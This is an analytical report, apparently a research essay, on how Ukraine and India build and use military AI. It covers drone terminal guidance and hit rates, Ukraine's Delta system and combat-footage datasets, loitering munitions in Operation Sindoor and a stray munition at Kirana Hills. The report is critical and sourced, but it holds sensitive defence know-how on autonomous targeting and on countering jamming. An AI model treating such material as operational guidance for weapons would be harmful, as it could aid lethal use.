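From then until impact, a small computer on the drone finds the truck in each new camera frame and measures how far it is from the center. If the truck has moved left, the drone turns left. Because the camera and the computer are both on the drone, the jammer has no signal to cut. The module costs $50 to $100.

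The pilot has still chosen the truck, but if the link fails after that, nobody can call the drone off. How much this matters depends on the distance left to fly. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, put it at 400 to 500 metres for The Fourth Law's module, or less than 20 seconds at 100 kilometres per hour. Bondar's interviewees reported an average of about one kilometre for the better systems and two kilometres in ideal conditions. At the same speed, two kilometres would take more than a minute.

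AI guidance spread widely among FPV drones in 2025, and fixed-wing drones that strike farther behind the front followed in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. In July, *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) described the Vyriy 15, a cheap FPV drone with terminal guidance that had reportedly hit Russian supplies 110 kilometres away.

Drones that take their commands through an optical fibre instead of by radio weaken the argument that jamming forces an army to hand decisions to software. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in September that these drones make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pilot keeps the picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, so fibre won't suit every mission.

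### Hit rates, with and without guidance

Bondar reported that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. She estimated that this reduced the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

If every drone has the same chance of hitting and one miss doesn't affect the next attempt, the average number of drones per hit is one divided by the hit rate. A commander who wants to be fairly sure of a hit needs more than the average, so the last column gives the number needed for a 90% chance of at least one hit.

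| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 7 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

Ukraine planned to pay roughly $600 per drone in 2025. At that price and a hit rate of 15%, each hit costs about $4,000. If a $100 terminal guidance module raised the rate to 75%, the cost would fall to a little over $900. The module would save money even if it raised the hit rate much less than the interviewees said.

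The hit rate without AI guidance is the least reliable figure here. The same study gives 10–15% for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones but 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, also used 30–50% without AI and about 80% with it. For a good pilot, guidance therefore cuts the average from two or three drones per hit to just over one, which is still valuable but much smaller than the eightfold saving a novice might see. Bondar's summary, that strikes become three to four times as likely to succeed, fits a starting rate of 20% better than one of 10%.

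These figures are all informed estimates. Bondar's come from interviews. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell guidance modules. None of the figures comes from a published trial in which guided and unguided drones attacked similar targets under similar jamming. "Hit" is also a loose term. Operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily in a spot that would destroy it.

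The later evidence is more limited. RBC-Ukraine reported that a front-line unit's first ten launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit. That is encouraging, but a module with a true hit rate of 80% would hit all ten targets in about one such test in nine. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* quotes a pilot who struck what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said he could not have reached it without guidance.

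A good rate may not last, either. The success rate of the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range drone, fell steeply over a long period before its maker, Fire Point, saw signs of improvement, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. The FP-1 faces different defences from a small FPV drone, but Russian units have good reason to try to defeat terminal guidance with measures such as smoke, decoys and nets. Guidance clearly helps, but it is unknown whether it still raised hit rates to 70–80% in late 2026.

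### Brave1 and Delta

Brave1, the state body that gives grants to weapons developers, also gets new products approved so that the military can buy them. A related program, Test in Ukraine, tests them in combat. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* presents the two as parts of one system for getting weapons from developers to the front. A small company can build a guidance module, have a brigade test it and sell it to the state without first partnering with a large arms maker.

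Delta gives the military a shared digital map of the battlefield. If a reconnaissance drone finds a howitzer, someone marks it on the map, and an artillery officer or a drone team nearby can see it on a phone or tablet. The system takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text every day. Some of the sound comes from Zvook, a network of microphone stations that cost about $500 each and can recognise an approaching drone or cruise missile. Warnings typically appear in Delta within 12 seconds, so crews can keep many radars hidden by leaving them off until they need them.

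VEZHA, a streaming service within Delta, carries more video than staff could watch, so it uses AI to move feeds with fighting or vehicles up the list and feeds of empty fields down. In early 2025 people still did most of the identifying of what the cameras had filmed. By August 2026 the software was processing more than 100,000 video streams a month and detecting 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reported in October that the software takes 2.2 seconds to detect a piece of Russian equipment.

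Used this way, Delta is a decision-support system, like Maven in the United States. The ministry did not give a false-alarm rate, so the 70% figure is hard to judge. A program can find most of the tanks in a video while also flagging every tractor. The analyst then has to reject the tractors, because false alarms endanger their drivers.

### Combat footage as training data

Volunteers began the collection in 2022, when Russian columns were driving along Ukrainian roads. They gathered video from roadside cameras, labelled the vehicles and trained programs to recognise them. Then the Russians withdrew from the north and the columns disappeared. A tank filmed from a roadside pole looks little like one filmed from high above, so the team, which became the defence ministry's Avengers group, had to start again with drone footage.

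Labelling is slow because someone has to go through the frames and name each vehicle. The ministry didn't have enough staff, so volunteers and private companies did much of it under common rules. The group set aside separate images for testing, including tanks under nets and in bushes, so that a model could not score well by memorising its training pictures. It found that small models trained for one kind of camera or altitude were more accurate than a single large one. Small models can also run on the cheap chips that fit in a drone.

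By August 2026 the collection held 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most of them came from Delta.

Developers are less impressed than politicians by the quantity of data. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer with the call sign Walrus, who builds drone AI for the National Guard, said that good labels mattered far more than the model. Other developers complained that footage varied widely in quality and was scattered across units and databases. A colleague with the call sign Jack said that spotting a Shahed at long range and tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres require different training. Still, analysts interviewed for the article thought Ukraine was well ahead of Russia in organising its data.

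Ukraine shares the data through two platforms. Brave1 runs the Dataroom, which it built with Palantir and opened in January 2026 (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, mostly to develop ways of finding and intercepting drones (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). The Avengers group runs Avengers Labs, which the Ministry of Defence opened to Ukrainian companies in August under a government resolution from March.

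A company applying to Avengers Labs must have no Russian owners or managers, no business in Russia, no sanctions against it and no operations in occupied territory. It then signs a licence and trains its models inside the ministry's system. These conditions are mainly meant to keep the data from Russia. The conditions listed on the ministry's website do not limit how autonomous the finished weapon may be.

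Ukraine gives allies access to its battlefield data on similar terms. In April it agreed to give German partners data from Delta. On 24 August, the day before the UN and Red Cross appeal, it made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). The two governments' declaration creates no legal obligations (UK government, *Joint Declaration of Intent*, 2026). In return for access, Britain offered help from its universities, researchers and technology companies. The two countries will also look into making low-power AI chips for drones.

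In September Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially technology that keeps working without communications or satellite navigation. The Ukrainian military removes identifying details from the footage and releases it after a delay, and the companies cannot download it (Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Presumably they can keep the models they train on it.

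The data already has uses far from the front. The first British trial turns buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor to protect a military site from spies and "protestors", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The British military is also considering using the data for decision support and target identification, according to a defence source cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). Private companies have their own footage. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, planned to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of it.

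### Interceptors, long-range drones and swarms

Among Ukraine's drones, interceptors have the best case for more autonomy. Russia sends large numbers of Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities, and an air-defence missile costs far more than the drone it shoots down. Ukraine therefore builds small drones that chase the attacking drones and ram them or explode beside them. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia escalated its attacks in 2026 with conventional and jet-powered drones while Ukraine developed interceptors in response. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia launched 96 strike drones in one attack on 28 August, about 70% of them with jet engines.

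A jet-powered drone gives a human pilot very little time to line up an interception. Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of these drones by late September. That rate covers every kind of air defence, so it does not show how well the interceptors do alone. The rate kept improving in October, but disruptions to Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian units rely on, threatened this progress (Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions*, 2026).

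The defence ministry said in June that new interceptors were already destroying Shahed drones autonomously and that one company had automated 95% of the process. It did not say whether the other 5% included a person approving each attack, which determines whether the interceptor is an autonomous weapon. Shaheds carry no crew, so the main danger is that an interceptor attacks a friendly drone or a crewed aircraft by mistake.

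Long-range drones need software to navigate. To reach a refinery deep inside Russia, a drone has to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border and then evade air defences, often by following more than 1,000 waypoints. Where satellite navigation fails, the onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images.

People still do much of the planning and guidance. The Lyutyi drone had reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian refineries by early 2025. One of its operators told Bondar that he received a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, timed to the minute. Analysts chose the target long before launch, and an operator mostly guided the final approach by hand. In late August 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky called for raising the number of long-range drones from just over 300 a day to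 1,000. Planning at that rate will be difficult without automating more of the process.

Drone swarms have progressed more slowly. As of March 2025, Ukraine had run only small experiments, and no group of drones could yet make decisions together and adapt. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. People set the target area, one drone scouted the route, and two bombers coordinated when to strike. These operations were far smaller than the 200-drone demonstrations on Chinese television, but they are more convincing evidence of coordination because the drones were under enemy fire.

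### Ground robots

Ground robots are slower than drones but may be saving more Ukrainian lives. Reaching a front-line position is often the most dangerous part of holding it, because Russia watches the roads and paths with drones. A tracked or wheeled robot can carry ammunition and water over the last few kilometres and bring a wounded soldier back.

Delta recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August (about 800 a day), according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). The total for the year had reached about 112,000 by early September. A mission here means only that a robot made the trip, so the count doesn't show how much it carried or whether it came back.

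Ukraine had ordered more than 22,000 ground robots for 2026, and thousands had reached units by July, according to the government newspaper Урядовий кур'єр (*Тисячі роботизованих комплексів уже в підрозділах*, 2026). On 25 August the procurement agency announced its first tender for supply and strike robots built to the ministry's specifications. The agency will not give any manufacturer more than half the order in a class (Mukhina, *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications*, 2026).

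Armed ground robots were still rare, and the best-known attacks used remote control. In December 2024, near Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces made their first assault without infantry. Dozens of ground robots and FPV drones cleared mines and fired on Russian positions, but people operated all of them remotely, as they did at Dobropillia. Autonomous navigation is harder on the ground than in the air because robots have to find a way around craters, fallen trees and wire. In early 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely started working on it for ground vehicles.

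Ukraine still needs armoured vehicles as well as robots. It has an 80% shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation, and a company that builds both sees robots as a complement to those vehicles (Mukhina, 2026, *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*). In December, soldiers and engineers were still developing robots for supply, evacuation and combat, and testing them in competitions, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers' Lives*.

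### Numbers delivered and planned

| System | Delivered or in use | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Drones of all kinds | About 2 million made in 2024 | About 4.5 million small attack drones to buy in 2025 |
| Drones with AI guidance | First purchase of 10,000 in 2024; one company had delivered over 50,000 modules by early 2026 | AI and computer vision on every front-line drone, with no date |
| Long-range drones | More than 300 a day in August 2026 | 1,000 a day |
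| Ground robots | Thousands with units by July 2026 | More than 22,000 ordered for 2026 |

The 10,000 AI-equipped drones in the first purchase were about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine made that year. The share has surely grown since, but the government has not published it. Company delivery figures don't show how many AI modules are in use, because some may be sitting in workshops or have been lost with their drones.

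Official Ukrainian figures need some caution. Vivdych (2026) pointed out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that one Ukrainian count in November 2026 had more than 4,000 robots hit since January, while the General Staff's tally for the whole period since 2022 was 3,213. The two may count different things, since a robot can survive a hit.

### What the software could not yet do

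The defence ministry describes two common uses for models trained on its data. In one, the operator picks a target and the drone steers itself on the final approach. In the other, people send an uncrewed system into an area, where it finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry did not explain that phrase, but if the logic includes attacking without human approval, the second use is an autonomous weapon. Drones operating without a pilot have reportedly already killed soldiers.

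Most other accounts from 2026 describe something more limited. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that pilots still flew the drones to their targets by hand in June, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for the military. In September the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that AI helped drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator (УНН, *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку*). These accounts are consistent with the ministry's if only a few units use drones that search for their own targets.

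Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, set out five steps to full autonomy: steering the last stretch to the target, dropping bombs, finding targets, navigating without satellites, and taking off and landing. In early 2025, only the first was in mass production. The company has since released a bombing module, but a person still has to designate the target.

Finding targets is the hardest step, especially when the target is a person. Ukrainian recognition software can label a human shape "infantry", but that label does not distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one in similar muddy clothing, or an attacker from someone trying to surrender. Vehicles are easier because a Russian tank has a distinctive outline, but both armies use inflatable decoys and some of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Bondar found that fog, snow, darkness and dense towns made recognition worse, and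 even well-trained operators often got confused.

The target's speed is also a problem. One manufacturer said its system could hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The manufacturer was probably describing good conditions, with a clear view and a target on a steady course, which drones don't often get when attacking Russian vehicles.

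The software also goes out of date. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still need people to identify targets and to retrain the software for new surroundings. When Russian crews weld new cages onto their tanks, a drone pilot can usually recognize the modified tanks on the first day, but someone in Ukraine has to collect footage, label it and update the model. Zvook's developers need about a week to train their microphone system to recognize the sound of a new drone.

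## What is India building?

In August 2026 India had hundreds of loitering munitions in service and more than a thousand on order, and its army was using AI to combine intelligence and predict where enemy units would be. India had tried out most of this technology against Pakistan in May 2025. Its drone swarms were still small, and its planned long-range attack drone with AI targeting existed only as a list of requirements.

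### Who decides and who pays

India has two bodies for military AI, both created by the Ministry of Defence's 2019 order, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force*. The order makes the Defence AI Council responsible for policy and the Defence AI Project Agency for projects.

The defence minister chairs the council, which includes the heads of the army, navy and air force. It is supposed to meet twice a year to set strategy, settle data-sharing questions, consider proposed purchases and review whether the military uses AI ethically and safely. The agency, under the ministry's top official for defence production, decides which projects come first, sets common technical standards and releases money as projects reach their milestones, but neither it nor the council builds weapons.

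The order gave the agency its 1 billion rupees a year for five years. It also required each of the three services to set aside the same amount from its own budget. If all three did so, the total would be 4 billion rupees (about $43 million) a year, which is still small for armed forces of India's size.

Much of the research takes place at the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the state body that designs many of India's weapons. According to OpenGov Asia, it has three laboratories for AI: the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics and two newer ones, one for AI and one for "cognitive technology". DRDO's other weapons laboratories have their own AI groups, which are meant to add AI to their existing products.

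Start-ups can get grants toward a prototype from iDEX, the innovation scheme. One of the services describes a problem, companies propose solutions, and iDEX funds the winners. In April 2026 its listed challenges included a swarm of cargo drones carrying 200 kilograms and self-driving supply trucks for the army. A company that builds a good prototype still needs an order from one of the services before it can sell in quantity.

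### Software in Operation Sindoor

India began Operation Sindoor, its attacks on Pakistan, on 7 May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The fighting lasted 88 hours, and the two countries used drones and missiles on a scale new to the region, according to Vayu Aerospace's *The Loitering Munitions of South Asia* (2026).

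Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems at the time, called Operation Sindoor India's first cross-border operation with heavy use of AI. In an October 2025 briefing, reported in ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, he said that 23 applications together gave commanders a picture of the battlefield and helped them assess damage after strikes. One collected and analysed electronic intelligence, and another forecast wind and weather 48 hours ahead so that gunners could aim long-range artillery more precisely.

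Sahni said the army's models combined 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements with live reports and predicted with 94% accuracy where a gun or missile unit would be. That accuracy is plausible for units that return to the same positions year after year, but the figure is hard to interpret because ThePrint did not report how many predictions there were, how the army checked them, or how close one had to be to count as accurate. The margin matters because a prediction within two kilometres would tell a drone pilot where to look but would be too imprecise for an artillery crew.

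Sahni said a human stayed "in the loop", which would make these programs decision-support systems like Maven and Delta. He also said the tools were developed in India and meant for use along all its borders, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025).

### Akashteer and the claim of a perfect defence

Akashteer is the Indian army's air-defence network. It merges tracks from several kinds of radar into one picture, which it shares with control rooms and gun crews. If three radars detect the same drone, the software has to combine their tracks into one, check that the drone isn't Indian, and pass the track to a weapon within range.

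In *Akashteer*, the government's Press Information Bureau credited the network with stopping every incoming projectile on the night of 9–10 May. An army major who supervised its operation also claimed 100% accuracy in an interview reported in Bhatt's *Akashteer didn't roar or flash it listened calculated struck Kamikaze drones* (2025). These claims are too strong, because on 10 May an Indian military spokesperson acknowledged limited damage at several air force stations. The bureau's earlier account, *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), says only that Indian infrastructure remained "largely unaffected" and doesn't mention Akashteer.

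Akashteer was also far from complete. The army had received just over 100 of a planned 455 units by early 2025, according to DefStrat, an Indian defence magazine. The magazine describes a separate air force network as the main place where commanders made decisions. The defence as a whole seems to have worked well. *Indian Drone Ecosystem* (2026), published in a journal of a government-funded think tank, reports that over 600 drones were destroyed, but calculating a success rate would also require the number that got through.

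The official descriptions do not make clear how much people decided. The press office wrote of "automated, real-time engagement decisions", and DefStrat described software that suggests which weapon to use and helps automate permission to fire. If the software can fire without a crew's approval, the network and its guns are together an autonomous weapon system, like a warship's automatic gun.

### Loitering munitions over Pakistan

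During the conflict it was unclear which drones India had used. SSPC (2025), a brief published that month, described reports of Harpy, Harop and Nagastra munitions as speculation without official confirmation. The government then confirmed on 14 May that India had used loitering munitions against radars and missile systems, each "finding and destroying" its target.

Most of the models Indian sources have since named have Israeli origins. CAPSS (2025), from an air-power think tank in New Delhi, lists the SkyStriker, which an Indian company builds with Israel's Elbit Systems, and the PALM 400. Press clippings collected by DRDO (2025) quote official sources as saying Israeli-designed Harops had attacked air defences in Karachi and Lahore. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh later said the Indian-made Nagastra had hit terrorist targets.

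India also appears to have used decoys. *The Drone Frontier* (2026), from the military think tank CENJOWS, describes the use of Banshee target drones, small jets that air-defence crews normally practise on. A Banshee can look like a fighter on radar. When an enemy crew switches on its radar to track the decoy, a munition like the Harop can follow the signal to its source.

### A munition that found no radar

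On 25 August 2026, the day of the UN and Red Cross appeal, General Anil Chauhan explained reports of a strike on the Kirana Hills, which are associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. Chauhan, who had been India's most senior military officer during the conflict, described a loitering munition that had missed its target.

Chauhan said India had sent many loitering munitions to search for radars around the nearby city of Sargodha before its air strikes, according to Telangana Today's *Loitering munition may have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2026). He said such a munition can circle for about two hours, and if it finds no target, "it will come and hit somewhere". He thought one of them must have hit a hill. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) identifies the weapon as a Harop and treats the accident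 as established, although Chauhan offered it as a likely explanation.

Dhruv Katoch, a retired major general, accepted that India had not intended to hit the hills but said the strike was "very, very accurately" placed, according to Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026). Such accuracy would be surprising if the drone had just run out of fuel. Katoch added that the United States became seriously concerned about the conflict only after this incident. The journalist Sushant Singh argued in The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor* that Chauhan's account exposed a danger of unintended nuclear escalation.

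Chauhan's remarks are nevertheless the best public evidence that India has used an autonomous weapon in combat. People chose the search area and the type of target, but the munition had to find a particular radar after launch. However, the Harop also has a camera, which an operator with a working link can use to approve or stop an attack. Chauhan didn't say whether anyone was watching, but an operator who still had control would presumably have brought the drone down far from a suspected nuclear site.

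The incident also raises a problem with the Red Cross proposal to ban weapons whose effects operators cannot adequately anticipate. A radar-hunting drone's targets are fairly predictable, since very few things other than military radars emit the signals it homes in on, but nobody could predict where this one would land if it found no target.

### Pakistan's statement to the Security Council

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, raised the conflict at the UN Security Council in September 2025. He said that, for the first time, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast cruise missiles capable of carrying nuclear warheads against another, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*. He presented this as a sign of the dangers of AI, which he said makes it easier to go to war and leaves less time for diplomacy.

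Asif had an interest in making India look reckless, but both governments say India sent loitering munitions into Pakistan, and Chauhan has since said that some of them searched for their own targets. It is less certain that they used AI. A seeker that homes in on radar signals can work with 1990s electronics, as the Harpy's does, and the cruise missiles did not need AI either.

Asif's account also leaves out Pakistan's own drones. India said it recovered pieces of Turkish-made Yiha drones, which are also one-way attack weapons. Neither country has published records of how its munitions chose their targets, so outsiders cannot tell how many attacks by either side were autonomous.

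### What was in service and what was on order

| System | What it does | Status on 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harop | Searches for radars, or attacks under an operator's control | In service, used against Pakistan |
| Nagastra-1 and 1R | Circles for up to an hour and attacks within 30 km | 480 bought earlier; 450 more on order |
| Agniveg | Flies up to 180 km to a designated target | 100 delivered |
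| Tata and Nibe loitering munitions | Locates, tracks and attacks targets about 100 km away | 840 ordered |
| NewSpace swarm | Coordinates attacks on vehicles, guns and bunkers | Delivered in small numbers |
| Long-Range Loiter Munition | Uses AI to find targets up to 1,000 km away | Sought, not ordered |
| Akashteer | Merges radar tracks and assigns weapons | In service |
| Project Sanjay | Combines reports from battlefield sensors | In service |
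| Military language model | Adds to the army's decision-support tools | Announced |

On 13 August, twelve days before the UN appeal, the defence ministry signed its largest recent order for loitering munitions, with contracts worth 15.8 billion rupees (about $170 million) for Tata Advanced Systems and Nibe. The army had asked for 840 munitions, with Tata to supply 64% and Nibe the rest, according to *Army inks Rs. 1,577 crore deals for long-range suicide drones* (Rana, 2026). The munitions will go to two new kinds of artillery unit: Shaktibaan regiments, which specialise in drones, and Divyastra batteries, which use drones alongside ordinary guns.

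The ministry said the system can "locate, track and engage" targets, in a statement carried by Prokerala's *Defence Ministry signs Rs 1,577-crore contracts for Loiter Munition Systems for army* (2026). That phrase could describe either an autonomous weapon or a drone with a camera and a pilot. The clearest technical requirement, reported in Business Today's *Indian Army signs ₹1,577 crore drone contracts With Tata, Nibe* (2026), is that the munitions must resist heavy jamming and spoofing (false navigation signals). As in Ukraine, jamming gives India a practical reason to put more of the guidance on board.

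The Nagastra is much smaller. It carries a one-kilogram warhead, and if it finds no target, its operator can call it back and recover it by parachute. The radar-hunting munition at Kirana Hills was evidently not recovered this way. The army ordered 450 of the newer Nagastra-1R in June 2025 for 1.58 billion rupees and announced their arrival in October 2026 (Rana, 2026, *Army inducts 450 desi kamikaze drones in largest single batch yet*). That is about $38,000 per munition, including launchers and other equipment. The American LUCAS costs slightly less and flies much farther.

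In June 2026 the army received 100 jet-powered Agniveg drones, which fly at 450 kilometres per hour. In trials, half the drones landed within five metres of the aim point even under heavy jamming, according to The Week's *Peacekeeper-Agniveg* (2026). Agnivegs attack designated targets such as command posts and supply depots, so a person seems to choose the target before launch, as with a cruise missile.

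In July, the army asked industry for a more ambitious weapon, the Long-Range Loiter Munition. It would carry a 25-kilogram warhead up to 1,000 kilometres and use AI-enabled targeting where satellite navigation fails, according to The Week's *Indian Army on the hunt for its next big AI-powered weapon* (2026). At the required minimum speed of 400 kilometres per hour, it would take about two and a half hours to reach its farthest targets. A missile launcher could have moved by then, so the drone would have to search for it, probably without a reliable link to its operator. Of the publicly described Indian programs, this one seems the most likely to produce an AI-guided autonomous weapon.

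In June, the Indian manufacturer SMPP and the European arms maker KNDS agreed to offer the army loitering munitions built in India (The Week, *Indian Army set to get indigenous 'search-and-destroy' loitering munitions*, 2026). The army had not ordered any.

### Swarms

India showed a drone swarm in public as early as January 2021, when 75 drones carried out mock attacks at the Army Day parade. The Bengaluru start-up NewSpace Research and Technologies has since supplied the army with a swarm. Manoj Joshi of the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, writes that it can reportedly reach at least 50 kilometres into enemy territory and home in on moving armoured columns, artillery and bunkers. He adds that much will depend on the quality of the AI that guides it. India has not shown that the swarm works in combat, whereas Ukraine's three-drone teams have attacked under fire.

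Other projects are further from battlefield use. The cargo swarm is an iDEX challenge. In early August the defence ministry also asked companies for information about 2,715 supply drones for high-altitude posts on the borders with China and Pakistan (Kumar, 2026, *MoD Seeks 2,715 Logistic Drones for Indian Army Border Operations*). The drones would carry loads where roads are bad or closed by snow, and would not need to select targets.

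### Missiles

India has shown the least AI in the category WION calls "smart missiles." It has excellent guided missiles, including the supersonic BrahMos, which it developed with Russia. The anti-ship version finds its target with a radar seeker that it switches on as it approaches. Like the American and Chinese anti-ship missiles, it may count as an autonomous weapon in some uses, whether or not it contains AI.

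On 25 August, Rajnath Singh approved the transfer of DRDO's conventional missile technology to private companies so they could manufacture the missiles, according to The Week's *Private firms can now produce DRDO-developed missiles* (2026). That should increase production, but the announcement concerned manufacturing rather than new guidance software.

The government said that the Akash air-defence missile system can fight in an "autonomous mode". This wording can mislead, because it means that a single crewed battery operates without orders from a control centre that directs several batteries.

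### Battlefield surveillance and border sensors

Project Sanjay does for Indian ground forces roughly what Akashteer does for air defence. It takes reports from ground and air sensors, checks them, removes duplicates and puts the result on one map for brigades, divisions and corps. The defence ministry launched it in January 2025 at a cost of about 24 billion rupees ($260 million) and planned to deliver it in stages between March and October that year. So it was probably only partly in place during Operation Sindoor, although Sahni said Trinetra, another army information system, was already linked to it.

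Sanjay cost about 24 times the Project Agency's annual AI budget, but it appears in the accounts as surveillance equipment.

Much of India's surveillance effort is on its borders, where the army has to watch long stretches of mountain. A January 2026 report in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026) describes plans to monitor low-altitude airspace along the frontiers with China and Pakistan. Small drones can fly too low for large radars to detect there, especially in valleys. The Border Security Force, a police force separate from the army, has tested fences fitted with thermal cameras and ground sensors since 2018, when it opened two trial stretches near Jammu. Animals and bad weather also set off the sensors, but software can sort the alarms.

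India can see less from space than China. The head of India's space agency said in May 2025 that at least ten satellites were working around the clock for national security, while the Pentagon says China has more than 500 that can collect intelligence. The two counts probably use different definitions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When satellites take pictures less often, an army trying to predict where missile launchers will be has to work from older data.

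### Target identification and the army's AI plan

Sahni's predictive models help identify targets by narrowing the search. Recognising a particular vehicle in a drone's video takes different training data, and India's disadvantage there is hard to fix with money. Ukraine has 5 million labelled frames from years of combat, while India's most recent conflict lasted four days, much of it at long range.

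The Indian army plans to use AI more widely by the 2026-27 financial year, which ends in March 2027. The plan covers drone swarming, real-time battlefield monitoring, combat simulations for training, information warfare and decision support (Dutta, 2025, *Army plans rollout of AI by 2026-27*). The first priorities included chatbots and language-model tools that summarize long reports. Most of the plan is therefore surveillance, decision support and office work. Drone swarming is the part most likely to lead to autonomous weapons.

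At a briefing in October 2025, Sahni promised a language model built for the military within about six months. In April 2026, the defence ministry was still discussing a 3-billion-rupee ($32 million) centre for military AI with the Indian company Sarvam AI and others, according to *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub* (Kaur, 2026). TelecomLive's *Art of AI war* reported that officials wanted to depend less on foreign models. Their concern is reasonable, since a foreign company or government could cut off access during a war.

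The army has been more specific about drones. In April it published a nearly 50-page document telling companies and universities what it wanted in 30 types of drone and loitering munition, with almost 80 variants (ThePrint's *Army unveils technology roadmap for unmanned aerial systems, loitering munitions* (2026)). Their uses include surveillance, air defence and supply, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Army unveils technology roadmap for unmanned aerial systems loitering munitions*. Companies can now design for a known need, but having so many variants could split orders into batches too small to bring down the price.

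### Parts, procurement and research

Experts cited in CNA's *'Nobody is going to help us'* (2026) say India's drone companies depend on imported components and struggle to plan because military orders are unpredictable. China, one of the two countries India is arming against, is the cheapest source of many motors, batteries and cameras. In February 2025 the government cancelled orders for 400 supply drones because they contained Chinese parts. American companies have the same problem, but the Pentagon can place much bigger orders to encourage new suppliers.

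India also imports the powerful chips used to train large AI models. As in China, a shortage would affect language models more than drones.

Rana reported in October that the defence ministry had acknowledged, in a document, that Indian industry could not supply specialised drones, anti-drone equipment and loitering munitions during Operation Sindoor. Since then the armed forces have used emergency powers and fast-track purchases to avoid the ordinary process, which can take years. This has worked fairly well, with the Nagastra order taking a little over a year to arrive, only slightly longer than the contract allowed.

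However, emergency buying favours existing products, and new autonomous systems need research first. Business Standard's *Build first, sell later* (2026) says limited research and development is holding back the partnership between the military and industry. The 1,000-kilometre drone will test whether companies can do more of this work, because the army chose a procedure in which they pay for the development themselves. A large group like Tata can take that risk, but a start-up might not survive if no order came.

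### Is India "investing heavily"?

WION's phrase fits India's drone purchases much better than its AI spending. Since Operation Sindoor, the armed forces have signed emergency contracts worth about 300 billion rupees (about $3.2 billion), mostly for drones, anti-drone systems, radars and electronic warfare equipment, according to Rana's October report. That is 15 times the value of the first batch of emergency contracts in June 2025, and more than the $2.6 billion Ukraine planned to spend on small attack drones that year. But the Indian figure includes a lot of other equipment, and Rana did not give the share for drones.

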